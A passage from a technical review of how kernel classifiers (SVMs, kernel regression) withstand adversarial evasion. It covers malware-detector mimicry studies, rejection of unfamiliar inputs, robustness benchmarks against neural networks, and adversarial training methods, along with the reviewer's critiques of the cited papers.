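2. A one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel trains on the same features, using only legitimate files.
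3. A second one-class SVM takes the scores of the other two as its input and also trains only on legitimate files.

The last SVM encloses the region where the pairs of scores for legitimate files typically fall. If the forest classifies an altered malicious file as legitimate but the first one-class SVM scores it as unusual, its pair of scores falls outside this region.

Russu tested the combination on the same collection of PDF files and on 6,776 Flash files, which contain code in a related language, ActionScript. Each of five runs used 70% of the files for training and the rest for testing. The mimicry attack added to each malicious file the function calls of an increasing number of legitimate files, up to 50 for JavaScript and 6 for ActionScript. Without an attack, the combined classifier performed about as well as the best random forest. Under attack, the forests' detection rates fell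 considerably, most of all on ActionScript, while the combined classifier's fell much less.

Russu fixed the false-positive rate at 0.2% for JavaScript in PDF files and 1% for ActionScript in Flash files. These rates are low, but the test sets held only about 1,570 legitimate PDF files and 1,330 legitimate Flash files, so the thresholds depended on about 3 and 13 false alarms.

The attack was also a weak form of mimicry. Adding the function calls of 50 legitimate files to a malicious file doesn't make it look like any one of them. Its call counts may be far higher than a normal file's, and it still contains the calls typical of malware. A one-class SVM detects this kind of anomaly well. An attacker who knew about the one-class SVM could add fewer calls and choose them to keep both scores low, but Russu did not test such an attack.

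### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier can also reject an input instead of assigning it a class. It does so when a measure of the input's familiarity, such as the highest class score or the sum of its similarities to the training examples, falls below a threshold. A security system can block rejected inputs or pass them to an analyst.

*Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Jain and Boult, 2014) defines a compact abating probability model, in which the probability that an input belongs to a class decreases as the input moves away from that class's known data. Any input whose probability is below a fixed threshold counts as unknown.

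W-SVM works in two stages. First, a one-class SVM for each known class decides whether the input is close enough to that class for the class to be considered. Then an ordinary SVM with a Gaussian kernel separates the class from the others. W-SVM converts the second SVM's score into two probabilities, that the input belongs to the class and that it belongs to none of the others, and multiplies them. Both conversions use the Weibull distribution, which describes extreme values, because the scores closest to the boundary matter most.

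Mendes Júnior and colleagues point out that the one-class stage, not the Weibull distributions, bounds the accepted region. The second stage makes the method better at distinguishing known classes. UCCS, the university where Boult works, describes W-SVM as generally more accurate than the group's simpler method but says it needs more computation. Scheirer and colleagues tested W-SVM on recognising objects and printed characters, with unfamiliar classes but no attacker.

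### Distances in learned features

Because ordinary pictures of the same thing can be far apart in pixel values, several methods measure distance in the features that a neural network computes. The deep RBF networks of Habib Zadeh and colleagues turn an image x into features f(x) and compute a distance to each class k,

dₖ(x) = ‖Aₖᵀ f(x) + bₖ‖ₚᵖ, with p = 1 or 2,

where training sets Aₖ and bₖ. The network predicts the class with the smallest distance, and rejects the image if even that distance exceeds a threshold T. Training makes the distance to the correct class small and penalises any distance to a wrong class that is below a chosen margin.

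Without rejection, the best version classified 99.2% of MNIST test images correctly, compared with 99.1% for an ordinary network with the same feature layers. Habib Zadeh and colleagues then lowered T until accuracy fell to 98% or 95%, which means the network rejected hundreds of the 10,000 test images. For each of 100 images, they tried to make the network output each of the nine wrong digits. The table gives the average number of wrong digits per image for which the attack succeeded.

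| Network | Clean accuracy | Single-step attack | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 1.80 | 1.03 |
| Deep RBF | 98% | 0.79 | 3.93 |
| Deep RBF | 95% | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Deep RBF, trained with noise | 98% | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Deep RBF, trained with noise | 95% | 0.15 | 0.03 |

Habib Zadeh and colleagues conclude that deep RBF networks are much more resistant than the ordinary network. The table supports this for the single-step attack. However, the iterative attack succeeded almost four times as often against the deep RBF network with 98% accuracy as against the ordinary network, although the successful attacks on the deep RBF network required changes about 3.5 times as large.

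The attacks' low success rates in the last row may partly reflect a poor search. The iterative attack did worse there than the single-step one, which Athalye and colleagues list as a warning sign of a faulty search. The attacks also came from a standard software library with default settings, and nobody adapted them to the rejection rule.

Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues adapted the attack to the defence in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (2019). They started from Neural Reject, an earlier method that puts a Gaussian-kernel SVM on a network's last hidden layer. As *FADER* (2020) explains, the SVM's scores reflect an input's distance to the support vectors, so a threshold on them rejects inputs far from the training data. This method is weak because even a small change to an image can make its last-layer features look just like those of another class.

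Deep Neural Rejection therefore trains a Gaussian-kernel SVM on each of three layers, and a fourth such SVM combines their scores. To avoid overfitting, the fourth SVM is trained on the others' scores for images outside their own training data. The system rejects an image if its highest combined class score is no greater than a threshold θ.

An attack that only lowers the score of the correct class y may end in the rejection region and fail. Sotgiu and colleagues' attack instead minimises

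s_y(x′) − max over j ≠ y of s_j(x′),

where the maximum covers the real classes but not rejection. This encourages the search to raise the score of a wrong class as well. To escape local minima, the attack tries ten increasing step lengths at every step and keeps the best result.

The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, with 10,000 training images and 1,000 test images in each of five runs. The threshold θ was set to reject 10% of unaltered images. Small attacks moved the images into unfamiliar parts of the feature space, and the rejection rate rose. With larger budgets, the altered images became indistinguishable from real members of the wrong class, and both rejection methods failed. Deep Neural Rejection did slightly better than Neural Reject, and both did better than a network without rejection.

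The defense fails at larger budgets because an attacker can mimic another class in the features that the network computes. The image doesn't need to look like that class to a person if a moderate change to the pixels produces the class's features. Using several layers makes this harder, since one change has to produce convincing features in all of them.

The scoring rule favours the methods with rejection. Sotgiu and colleagues count a rejected image as correct under attack but as an error without one. A system that rejected everything would therefore score 100% under any attack and 0% without one. This makes the 10% rejection rate on unaltered images an essential part of the result. A mail filter with that rate would hold back one in ten legitimate messages.

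### Mimicry in real PDF files

Russu's attacks changed feature values, not files. A real attacker has to produce a file that still works, which could make mimicry harder than it was in the simulations. But the attacker may also be able to make changes that were not allowed in the simulations, such as removing objects.

The best-known test concerns Hidost, a detector that applies a Gaussian-kernel SVM to 6,087 yes-or-no features of a PDF file's structure. Its developers reported that the strongest mimicry attack they could conceive raised the number of missed files only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, then used an automated search to find working variants of 500 malicious files, and reported finding variants that evaded Hidost for all 500. Of the 2,859 evading variants they found, 761 only added features, so an attacker could succeed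 without removing any. They blame features that reflect malware authors' accidental habits and have no necessary connection to malicious behaviour.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, found that the figure of 100% was too high because a programming error had caused the test to use the wrong feature values. With the error corrected, the search failed on 16 of 100 test files. Against an updated version of Hidost, which merges similar features into 961 partly to resist evasion, the search failed on only 2 files.

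The Gaussian kernel was too wide to make these detectors enclosing in any useful sense. Tong and colleagues used γ = 0.0025, so two files that differ in 100 features have a similarity of 0.78. With 961 binary features, no two files can have a similarity below 0.09. No possible file is therefore far enough from the training data for its score to settle at the limit value.

Tong and colleagues' remedy relies on conserved features, which an attacker cannot change in isolation without breaking the malware. They found 8 in the original detector and 7 in the updated one. Holding these features fixed limits mimicry, but only weakly with such a wide kernel. A malicious file that copies a legitimate one in everything except 8 conserved features still has a similarity of 0.98 to it, so the classifier has to learn that these few differences matter.

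The defender repeatedly attacks the current classifier, adds the evading examples to the training data as malicious, and retrains. The attacks used in training can be real files from the automated search, or simulated changes to feature values, with or without the rule that conserved features stay fixed. The table shows the share of the 100 test files for which the automated search failed to find an evading variant after retraining.

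| Attack used in retraining | Original detector | Updated detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 2% |
| Simulated, any feature may change | 62% | 70% |
| Simulated, conserved features fixed | 87% | 100% |
| Real files from the automated search | 96% | 98% |

Retraining classifiers on real files protected them mainly against the attack that had produced those files. Against another attack, which uses a neural network to choose features to add, the robustness of these classifiers fell to 0% in most cases. The classifiers retrained with fixed conserved features stopped that attack every time.

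With fixed conserved features, the retrained classifiers still separated unaltered malicious and legitimate files almost perfectly, but they detected somewhat less malware at the very low false-positive rates that a busy mail server needs. Using only the 8 conserved features reduced accuracy far more. That classifier resisted every attack by the automated search, but at a false-positive rate of 4% it missed 11% of unaltered malware.

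Better features can provide robustness that a kernel cannot. Tong and colleagues also tested a Gaussian-kernel SVM with 135 features describing the content of a PDF file instead of its structure. With numerical features, the SVM resisted the automated search on only 2% of the test files. This rose to 100% when they recorded only whether each feature was zero.

The hardest case for all these detectors is reverse mimicry, in which the attacker inserts malicious code into a legitimate file, so the result still resembles one. Some of these files evaded even classifiers that used only conserved features, because the structural features did not cover the places where the code was. Retraining on all features with the conserved ones fixed did better, by almost 20 percentage points on the updated Hidost, but did not stop every file. Tong and colleagues suggest that detectors based on file structure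 may be inherently difficult to harden.

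## Measured robustness, with and without adversarial training

The PDF detectors resisted the automated search well only after Tong and colleagues retrained them on attacks. Yadav and colleagues measured how robust kernel classifiers are without such training, and compared them with neural networks on the same data.

### Models, data and attacks

The most detailed results are for FashionMNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST, each a set of small grey images in ten classes. The study also covers SVHN, some pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, and three tabular data sets.

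The kernel machines were ridge regression, logistic regression and SVMs, each with a Gaussian or a Laplacian kernel. The neural networks were a fully connected network and LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. Yadav and colleagues also trained WideResNet-28-10, a much larger convolutional network, to check whether LeNet did badly only because it is small.

They chose each model's settings by clean accuracy alone. This leaves robustness to chance, because two settings with almost the same clean accuracy can differ greatly in how well they withstand attack.

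The study searched for evading inputs with two gradient-based attacks: projected gradient descent (PGD), with 100 steps each a tenth of the budget long, and APGD-CE, which adapts its step length as it runs. Both maximise the cross-entropy loss, which is −log of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. The study reports the lower of the two robust accuracies and uses the gradient-free SPSA attack as a separate check for gradient masking.

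Kernel ridge regression took about 30 seconds to train on FashionMNIST, compared with 5 minutes for the fully connected network and 15 minutes for its adversarially trained version.

### Accuracy as the budget grows

The table gives the percentage of test images still classified correctly under the gradient-based attacks. Each budget is the most an attack can change any one pixel.

| Classifier | Fashion, 0 | Fashion, 8/255 | Fashion, 20/255 | KMNIST, 0 | KMNIST, 8/255 | KMNIST, 20/255 | KMNIST, 40/255 |
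|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 30.7 | 0.1 |
| LeNet | 90.5 | 26.9 | 0.2 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 57.6 | 4.1 |
| Laplacian ridge regression | 90.3 | 66.3 | 30.4 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 69.5 | 13.5 |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 88.2 | 73.0 | 48.2 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 62.6 | 12.5 |
| Laplacian SVM | 90.0 | 69.1 | 34.8 | 90.5 | 82.9 | 60.4 | 11.4 |
| Gaussian SVM | 89.6 | 50.7 | 8.3 | 93.1 | 83.0 | 49.5 | 3.9 |

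On FashionMNIST, the kernel machines are much more accurate than the neural networks even at small budgets. At 8/255, LeNet's accuracy is 26.9%, while the worst of these kernel machines reaches 50.7%. LeNet's small size doesn't explain its poor result, because WideResNet starts with the highest accuracy and loses it fastest.

The results on KMNIST are more mixed. At 8/255, both networks are still more accurate than every kernel machine in the table, and WideResNet leads the best kernel machine by eight points. At 12/255, WideResNet is still slightly ahead of Laplacian ridge regression, with 84.2% against 82.5%. By 20/255, the order has reversed. QMNIST shows a similar crossover between 12/255 and 20/255. Kernel machines therefore lose accuracy more gradually on all three data sets, but whether they are more robust depends on the budget.

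The most striking result comes from Gaussian logistic regression on KMNIST. With a budget of 40/255, it keeps 73.4% accuracy. An adversarially trained LeNet keeps 28.0%, an adversarially trained fully connected network 20.1%, a Gaussian SVM 16.2% and Gaussian ridge regression 12.5%. (These are the figures in the study's main text. Its detailed results give the Gaussian SVM only 3.9%, as in the table.)

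At 40/255, the adversarially trained networks are at a disadvantage, because they face changes two and a half times as large as any in their KMNIST training, which used a budget of only 16/255. The result shows that ordinary logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel can keep more accuracy at a large budget than networks trained against a smaller one, but not that it would beat a network trained at 40/255.

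Yadav and colleagues also compared the models image by image, repeating the attack with different budgets on several hundred test images from each data set to find the smallest budget that succeeded. On FashionMNIST, they used only images that every model classified correctly, so that differences in clean accuracy would not affect the comparison. For the median image, fooling the logistic kernel machine took a larger change than fooling either adversarially trained network. On KMNIST, the change was nearly twice as large.

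The largest two-class gap they report is in telling T-shirts from bags, where Gaussian kernel logistic regression was 70.3 percentage points more accurate than the fully connected network at 20/255.

### Why models with the same kernel differ so much

At 40/255 on KMNIST, the three Laplacian machines fall between 11% and 14%, while the Gaussian ones range from 3.9% to 73.4%. The kernel alone therefore can't explain the robustness of Gaussian logistic regression.

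One likely cause is how closely each model fits its training data. Yadav and colleagues tuned a penalty on the function norm for ridge regression and the SVM, but for logistic regression they tuned only the length scale and the learning rate. Stopping gradient training before convergence also acts as a penalty. With the squared loss, t steps of size η fit a fraction 1 − (1 − ημ)ᵗ of the labels' component along a kernel matrix eigenvector with eigenvalue μ, which is roughly the effect of a ridge penalty of 1/(ηt). The logistic case is similar but has no such simple formula. If the logistic models stopped early, they would have fitted the broad pattern of the data but fitted many individual examples poorly.

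A small example shows how this could both increase robustness and reduce clean accuracy. The kernel is the Laplacian with γ = 1, the malicious training examples are at −0.5, 0 and 1, and the legitimate ones are at 0.5, 3 and 3.5. The legitimate example at 0.5 is unusual because it lies among the malicious ones.

- With almost no ridge penalty, the classifier fits every example exactly. Its boundary lies halfway between the malicious example at 0 and the unusual one at 0.5, so an attacker at 0 has to move only 0.25.
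- With a very large penalty, all examples have almost equal weight, and the malicious ones outvote the unusual one. An attacker at 0 then has to move 1.76, but the classifier gets every legitimate input near 0.5 wrong.

The measured accuracies fit this pattern. Logistic regression has lower clean accuracy than almost all the other models. On FashionMNIST, its Gaussian version reaches 87.0%, compared with 89.6% for the Gaussian SVM and 93.6% for WideResNet. A larger ridge penalty also raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy in most of the study's ablations.

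The explanation remains a hypothesis, because the models differ in more than their loss. Each has its own kernel width, chosen for clean accuracy. The SVM also handles ten classes by training a separate classifier for each pair, while the logistic model learns one score per class. Isolating the effect of the loss would require comparing models with the same width and clean accuracy, and checking whether the attack finds evading inputs equally well for both.

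### Colour photographs and tabular data

Kernel machines' advantage shrinks on harder images. On CIFAR-10, Yadav and colleagues tested only five pairs of classes, such as aeroplanes versus frogs. Kernel machines beat the fully connected network on four of the five, by at most 4%. LeNet was about as robust as the kernel machines under ℓ2 attacks and more robust under ℓ∞ attacks. These results are hard to reconcile with their statement that kernel machines are consistently more robust than both kinds of network on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, Laplacian ridge regression and the fully connected network were about equally robust.

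The tabular data sets need a different attack, since arbitrary changes can produce impossible records. The attack, CaFA, first learns rules that valid records obey. It then alters a record and uses a logic solver to fix any violations. The table gives percentage accuracy without an attack, then at attack budgets of 0.01 and 0.075. "RFM" stands for recursive feature machine.

| Classifier | Phishing | Bank Marketing | Adult |
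|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 94.8 / 42.0 / 31.5 | 87.8 / 84.3 / 64.6 | 84.3 / 64.2 / 60.0 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 92.6 / 31.1 / 32.2 | 89.7 / 85.7 / 85.9 | 72.4 / 51.2 / 40.0 |
| RFM | 95.2 / 63.5 / 41.8 | 89.7 / 75.0 / 70.8 | 80.8 / 38.0 / 30.4 |

No model is the most robust in every test. On Adult, a set of census records, the network is clearly more robust than either kernel method. Yadav and colleagues call Adult the only data set where kernel machines did worse, but on Phishing plain ridge regression also did worse than the network at two of the three budgets they tried.

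Ridge regression's accuracy on Bank Marketing barely changes, but this does not by itself show robustness. About 88% of the customers in that data set gave the same answer, so a classifier that always predicted it would score about 88% under any attack. The accuracies also cover only the records that obeyed the rules after each stage, so different figures can describe different records. This may be why ridge regression on Phishing appears slightly more accurate at the larger budget.

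### Could the attacks overstate robustness?

The check with SPSA found one clear case of gradient masking, in Laplacian classifiers with random features. The table shows such a classifier on KMNIST, with 50,000 features and the logistic loss.

| Largest change per pixel | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| 8/255 | 84.6% | 30.1% |
| 20/255 | 81.1% | 8.6% |
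| 40/255 | 71.2% | 8.1% |

This classifier would be among the most robust in the study if PGD were the only attack. The random frequencies for a Laplacian kernel come from a Cauchy distribution, which produces a few extremely large values. A cosine with a very high frequency adds only a faint ripple to the score, but its slope is proportional to the frequency, so it can dominate the gradient that PGD follows. SPSA estimates the gradient by comparing scores at points farther apart than these ripples, so the ripples distort its estimate much less.

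For the ordinary kernel machines, SPSA was always a weaker attack than PGD. On QMNIST, at the largest budget in the check, Gaussian logistic regression kept 65.2% accuracy under PGD and 82.3% under SPSA. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models do not mask gradients.

That conclusion is too strong. SPSA changed each pixel by at most 0.001 when comparing scores, and on a smooth score, comparisons over such small changes have the same errors as the gradient. Its estimates were also noisy, because the researchers averaged only 16 random directions for most models and 32 for logistic regression. In 784 dimensions, an average over 16 directions has a cosine similarity of only about 0.14 with the true gradient.

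There is also no SPSA result for the Gaussian logistic regression model that gave the 73.4% figure on KMNIST. Ripples are unlikely there too, because the same type of model passed the SPSA check on the other two data sets and its adversarially trained version passed it on KMNIST.

The choice of loss is a more serious concern. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

Σⱼ≠ᵧ pⱼ∇fⱼ − (1 − pᵧ)∇fᵧ,

where y is the true class, fⱼ is the score of class j and pⱼ its probability. Ridge regression on ten classes aims for scores of about 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. If the attack turns these scores directly into probabilities, the true class gets only 23% and each of the others 8.5%. The attack then puts a weight of 0.77 on lowering the true score and only 0.085 on raising that of any one rival. This resembles the attack on the highest score alone, which did so much worse than the ratio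 attack in Han and Rubinstein's ten-class test.

Neural networks trained with cross-entropy usually have much larger gaps between their scores, so the closest rival gets most of the weight once the attack has made some progress. The same attack may therefore work better against networks than against kernel machines. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that attacks tuned for networks might make kernel machines look more robust than they are, but they think this is unlikely because the loss surfaces should be smooth.

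A simple test would be to attack each rival class in turn, using the difference between its score and the true class's score. Another would be to start the search from a training example of another class. AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks that APGD-CE comes from, contains three other methods, including a targeted one that does much of this.

One result suggests that the attack's search may sometimes stall. On FashionMNIST, the accuracy of Laplacian logistic regression falls quickly to 33.8% at a budget of 32/255, but is still 30.6% at 40/255. Over the same range, the Laplacian SVM falls from 12.7% to 4.5%. Images still classified correctly as the budget grows may be far from the decision boundary, or the attack may fail to find a path to it.

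Ranzato and Zanella's proofs for a Gaussian SVM on MNIST are independent evidence that the kernel machines are robust at small budgets, since the proofs don't depend on the quality of an attack. They cover perturbations of up to 0.03 per pixel, about 8/255. No comparable proof covers the larger budgets, where the 2026 study finds the biggest differences on KMNIST and QMNIST.

Yadav and colleagues leave the study of confidence on unfamiliar inputs to future work, so their results don't test the predictions about scores far from the training data.

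### An earlier study found the opposite

Wang (2021) concluded in an MIT master's thesis, *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings*, that kernel classifiers and neural networks are non-robust in similar ways. Yadav and colleagues say that Wang tested SVMs with linear and Gaussian kernels, and reply that Gaussian and Laplacian kernel machines are robust if properly tuned.

Tuning can't fully explain the difference between the two studies' results, because the 2026 study tuned its models for clean accuracy and its Gaussian SVM still dropped to 8.3% on FashionMNIST at 20/255. That is better than LeNet's 0.2%, but too low for a security engineer's needs. The two studies disagree less about Gaussian SVMs than their summaries suggest, and the better results in the 2026 study come mostly from the Laplacian kernel and the logistic loss.

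Wang also found theoretical evidence that clean and robust accuracy are more likely than not to be misaligned. Wang concludes that anyone who wants a robust classifier should aim for robustness explicitly, by choosing a suitable family of models or by optimising robust accuracy in training.

### Why adversarial training is harder for kernels

Optimising robust accuracy means training against the worst change to each example. For a kernel machine, the problem is to minimise

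Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(yᵢ f(xᵢ + δᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖f‖²

over all functions f in the kernel's function space, where ℓ is a loss such as the hinge or logistic loss. With a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact formula. With a Gaussian or Laplacian kernel, it is the attacker's non-convex problem, and training has to solve it again for every example each time f changes.

Ordinary kernel training also relies on the representer theorem to write f as a finite sum of kernels centered at the training examples. The theorem holds because the loss depends on f only at those examples. Any part of f that is zero at all of them adds to the norm without changing the loss, so the best f has no such part. In adversarial training, the loss depends on f at every point within ε of an example, so a part that is zero at the examples may still lower the worst loss nearby. The best f may therefore not be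 a finite sum of those kernels.

Neural networks avoid the second problem because they have a fixed number of weights. One could imitate their training by repeatedly attacking the kernel machine and adding the altered examples to its data, but each round would add a kernel for each original example. With 60,000 images, 100 rounds would add as many as 6 million kernels. Three methods avoid this growth by changing the problem.

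### Attacking the image in feature space

Wu, Hu and Gu (2021), in *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients*, let the adversary move the example's image in feature space instead of the example itself. An input change of ℓ2 size ε moves the image by at most

ε′ = √(2κ(0) − 2κ(ε)),

where κ is again the kernel as a function of distance. The score can then fall by ε′‖f‖, as in the function-norm bound, except that an adversary in feature space can always reach this limit. Training minimises

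½‖f‖² + (C/n) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(f(xᵢ) + b) + ε′‖f‖).

The loss no longer contains the inner maximum and depends on f only through its norm and its values at the training examples, so the representer theorem applies again.

The paper prints the last term with a minus sign. With that sign, the adversary moves each example towards its correct class, and the objective rewards a large function norm instead of penalising it. The objective is also not convex in general, although the method is meant to solve a convex problem. The printed training steps contain the same sign, so if the experiments followed those steps, they did not test the intended method.

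To make training fast, each step uses one random training example and one random frequency from the kernel's Fourier features. The program stores only the random seeds and regenerates the frequencies when needed. After t steps on inputs with d features, the computation required is proportional to td, whereas computing all the kernel values for n examples takes time proportional to n²d.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on pairs of classes, such as automobiles and trucks from CIFAR, and reported that it withstood several attacks and trained about as fast as the ordinary version. On one task, telling 0s from 4s in a very large set of digits, all the accuracies they plot under PGD are roughly between 96% and 100%, which leaves little room for any defence to show a benefit.

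The larger difficulty is that a feature-space adversary can be far too strong. Suppose that a malicious and a legitimate image differ by a squared distance of 50 and the kernel is Gaussian with γ = 0.5. In feature space they are almost exactly √2 apart, so no classifier can keep both more than 0.707 from its boundary. A change of 8/255 in each of 784 pixels has an ℓ2 size of 0.88, which gives a feature-space radius of ε′ = 0.80. Training therefore treats both examples as indefensible, although the boundary can lie halfway between them in input space, 3.5 from each. Yadav and colleagues make the same objection in general terms, saying that such feature-space bounds are often over-conservative.

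### An exact solution for kernel regression

Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, use the same idea for regression, where the target y is a number instead of a class. Their adversary can add any vector d with ‖d‖ ≤ δ to the image of each example. This changes the prediction by anything from −δ‖f‖ to δ‖f‖, and the worst choice increases the existing error. The objective becomes

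(1/n) Σᵢ (|yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| + δ‖f‖)².

It differs from ridge regression in having the norm inside the square. This makes the amount of regularisation depend on the size of the errors. The training algorithm repeatedly solves an ordinary ridge regression problem with a weight for each example, and updates the ridge penalty to

δ² + δ · (average absolute error)/‖f‖.

Noisier data leave larger errors and so produce a stronger penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that δ can be set in proportion to 1/√n without knowing the noise level, whereas the best penalty for ridge regression depends on the noise level. On clean data, this default did about as well as, or better than, ridge regression with a penalty chosen by cross-validation.

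The method protects against input changes only under a condition. The objective is an upper bound on the worst squared error for every input change that moves the image by no more than δ. For the Gaussian kernel this means

‖Δx‖₂ ≤ √( (1/γ) ln(2/(2 − δ²)) ).

The paper has δ where this formula has δ², because its derivation omits a square. The difference is large for small δ. With γ = 1 and δ = 0.1, the correct radius is 0.071, but the printed formula gives 0.226. For the Laplacian kernel with the same values, the correct radius is 0.005 and the printed one is 0.051. Much of the range within the printed radii therefore has no guarantee.

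The experiments attacked the inputs themselves. The table shows R² for predicting the age of abalone, a shellfish, from eight physical measurements. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for predictions worse than that.

| Training | No attack | ℓ2 attack, 0.1 | ℓ∞ attack, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature-space adversary, default δ | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
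| Feature-space adversary, δ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature-space adversary, δ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input-space adversary, ℓ2 | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| Input-space adversary, ℓ∞ | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

The default setting made the model much more robust without reducing clean accuracy. A larger δ further improved robustness to the strongest attack but reduced clean R² by a third. The default also outperformed ridge regression under the strongest attack on four other data sets, though on two of them the gain was small compared with the uncertainty.

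These gains probably come more from the smaller function norm than from the guarantee, which with δ = 0.01 covers a change of 0.1 only if γ is below 0.005. A ridge penalty chosen for robustness instead of clean accuracy might therefore give some of the same benefit, but the comparison doesn't include one.

The weak results of input-space training are also surprising, since it targets the same changes that the attacks make, yet it ended up almost identical to ridge regression. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that their feature-space training problem is easier to optimise. If so, the experiment shows the value of a problem that can be solved exactly, not that feature-space attacks are a better model of real ones. Their paper leaves classification to future work. The objective would accept targets of +1 and −1 unchanged, but nobody has yet tested how well that works against evasion.

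### Penalising the gradient

Yadav and colleagues keep the adversary in input space and approximate what it can do. For a small change δ, the loss rises by about ℓ′ ∇f(x)·δ, where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss. By Hölder's inequality, the largest rise within the budget is ε|ℓ′| times the dual norm of the gradient. Replacing |ℓ′| with its largest possible value L gives the convex problem of minimising

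Σᵢ [ ℓ(yᵢ f(xᵢ)) + Lε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖* ] + (λ/2)‖f‖².

The logistic loss has L = 1, and the dual norm for an ℓ∞ budget is the ℓ1 norm. The penalty closely resembles Hein and Andriushchenko's Cross-Lipschitz regulariser, which uses the squared ℓ2 norm.

The loss now depends on both the value and the gradient of f at each training example, and the solution needs matching terms:

f(x) = Σᵢ [ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + βᵢ · ∇k(x, xᵢ) ],

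where the gradient of k is with respect to its second argument. For a Gaussian kernel this gradient is 2γ(x − xᵢ)k(x, xᵢ), which is zero at xᵢ but has a slope there. Training can therefore use βᵢ to flatten the function at an example without changing that example's own score.

The extra terms greatly increase the number of coefficients and the training time. Each βᵢ has one entry per input feature, so 60,000 images with 784 pixels need 47 million coefficients for two classes and would need 471 million for ten. Yadav and colleagues reduce the ten-class number to about 48 million by restricting the form of the βᵢ, which makes the ten-class problem non-convex. Training on ten classes took about 24 hours, compared with 30 seconds for ordinary logistic regression.

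On KMNIST, the resulting Gaussian classifier had an accuracy of 88.4% on clean images, 86.3% at an attack budget of 8/255 and 82.4% at 20/255. The best kernel machine in the earlier table kept 69.5% at 20/255. In the image-by-image comparison, the Gaussian classifier took larger changes to fool than any other model on FashionMNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST. A defender who expects only small changes might still prefer WideResNet, which kept 95.0% on KMNIST at 8/255 without adversarial training.

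The penalty comes with no guarantee at these budgets, because it does not account for how the gradient changes as the input moves. For QMNIST, training used a budget of 24/255, which allows an ℓ2 change of up to 2.6. The kernel's length scale was 2, so if the pixels ran from 0 to 1, the gradient could change completely within that 2.6. The method also requires a twice-differentiable kernel and loss, which excludes the Laplacian kernel and the SVM's hinge loss.

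It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the gradient penalty itself, because the adversarially trained model was trained differently from the ordinary one, with its own learning rate and an explicit penalty on the function norm. Ordinary Gaussian logistic regression was already very robust on KMNIST. Setting ε to zero in the new procedure gives logistic regression, so training that version for the same number of steps would provide a fair baseline.
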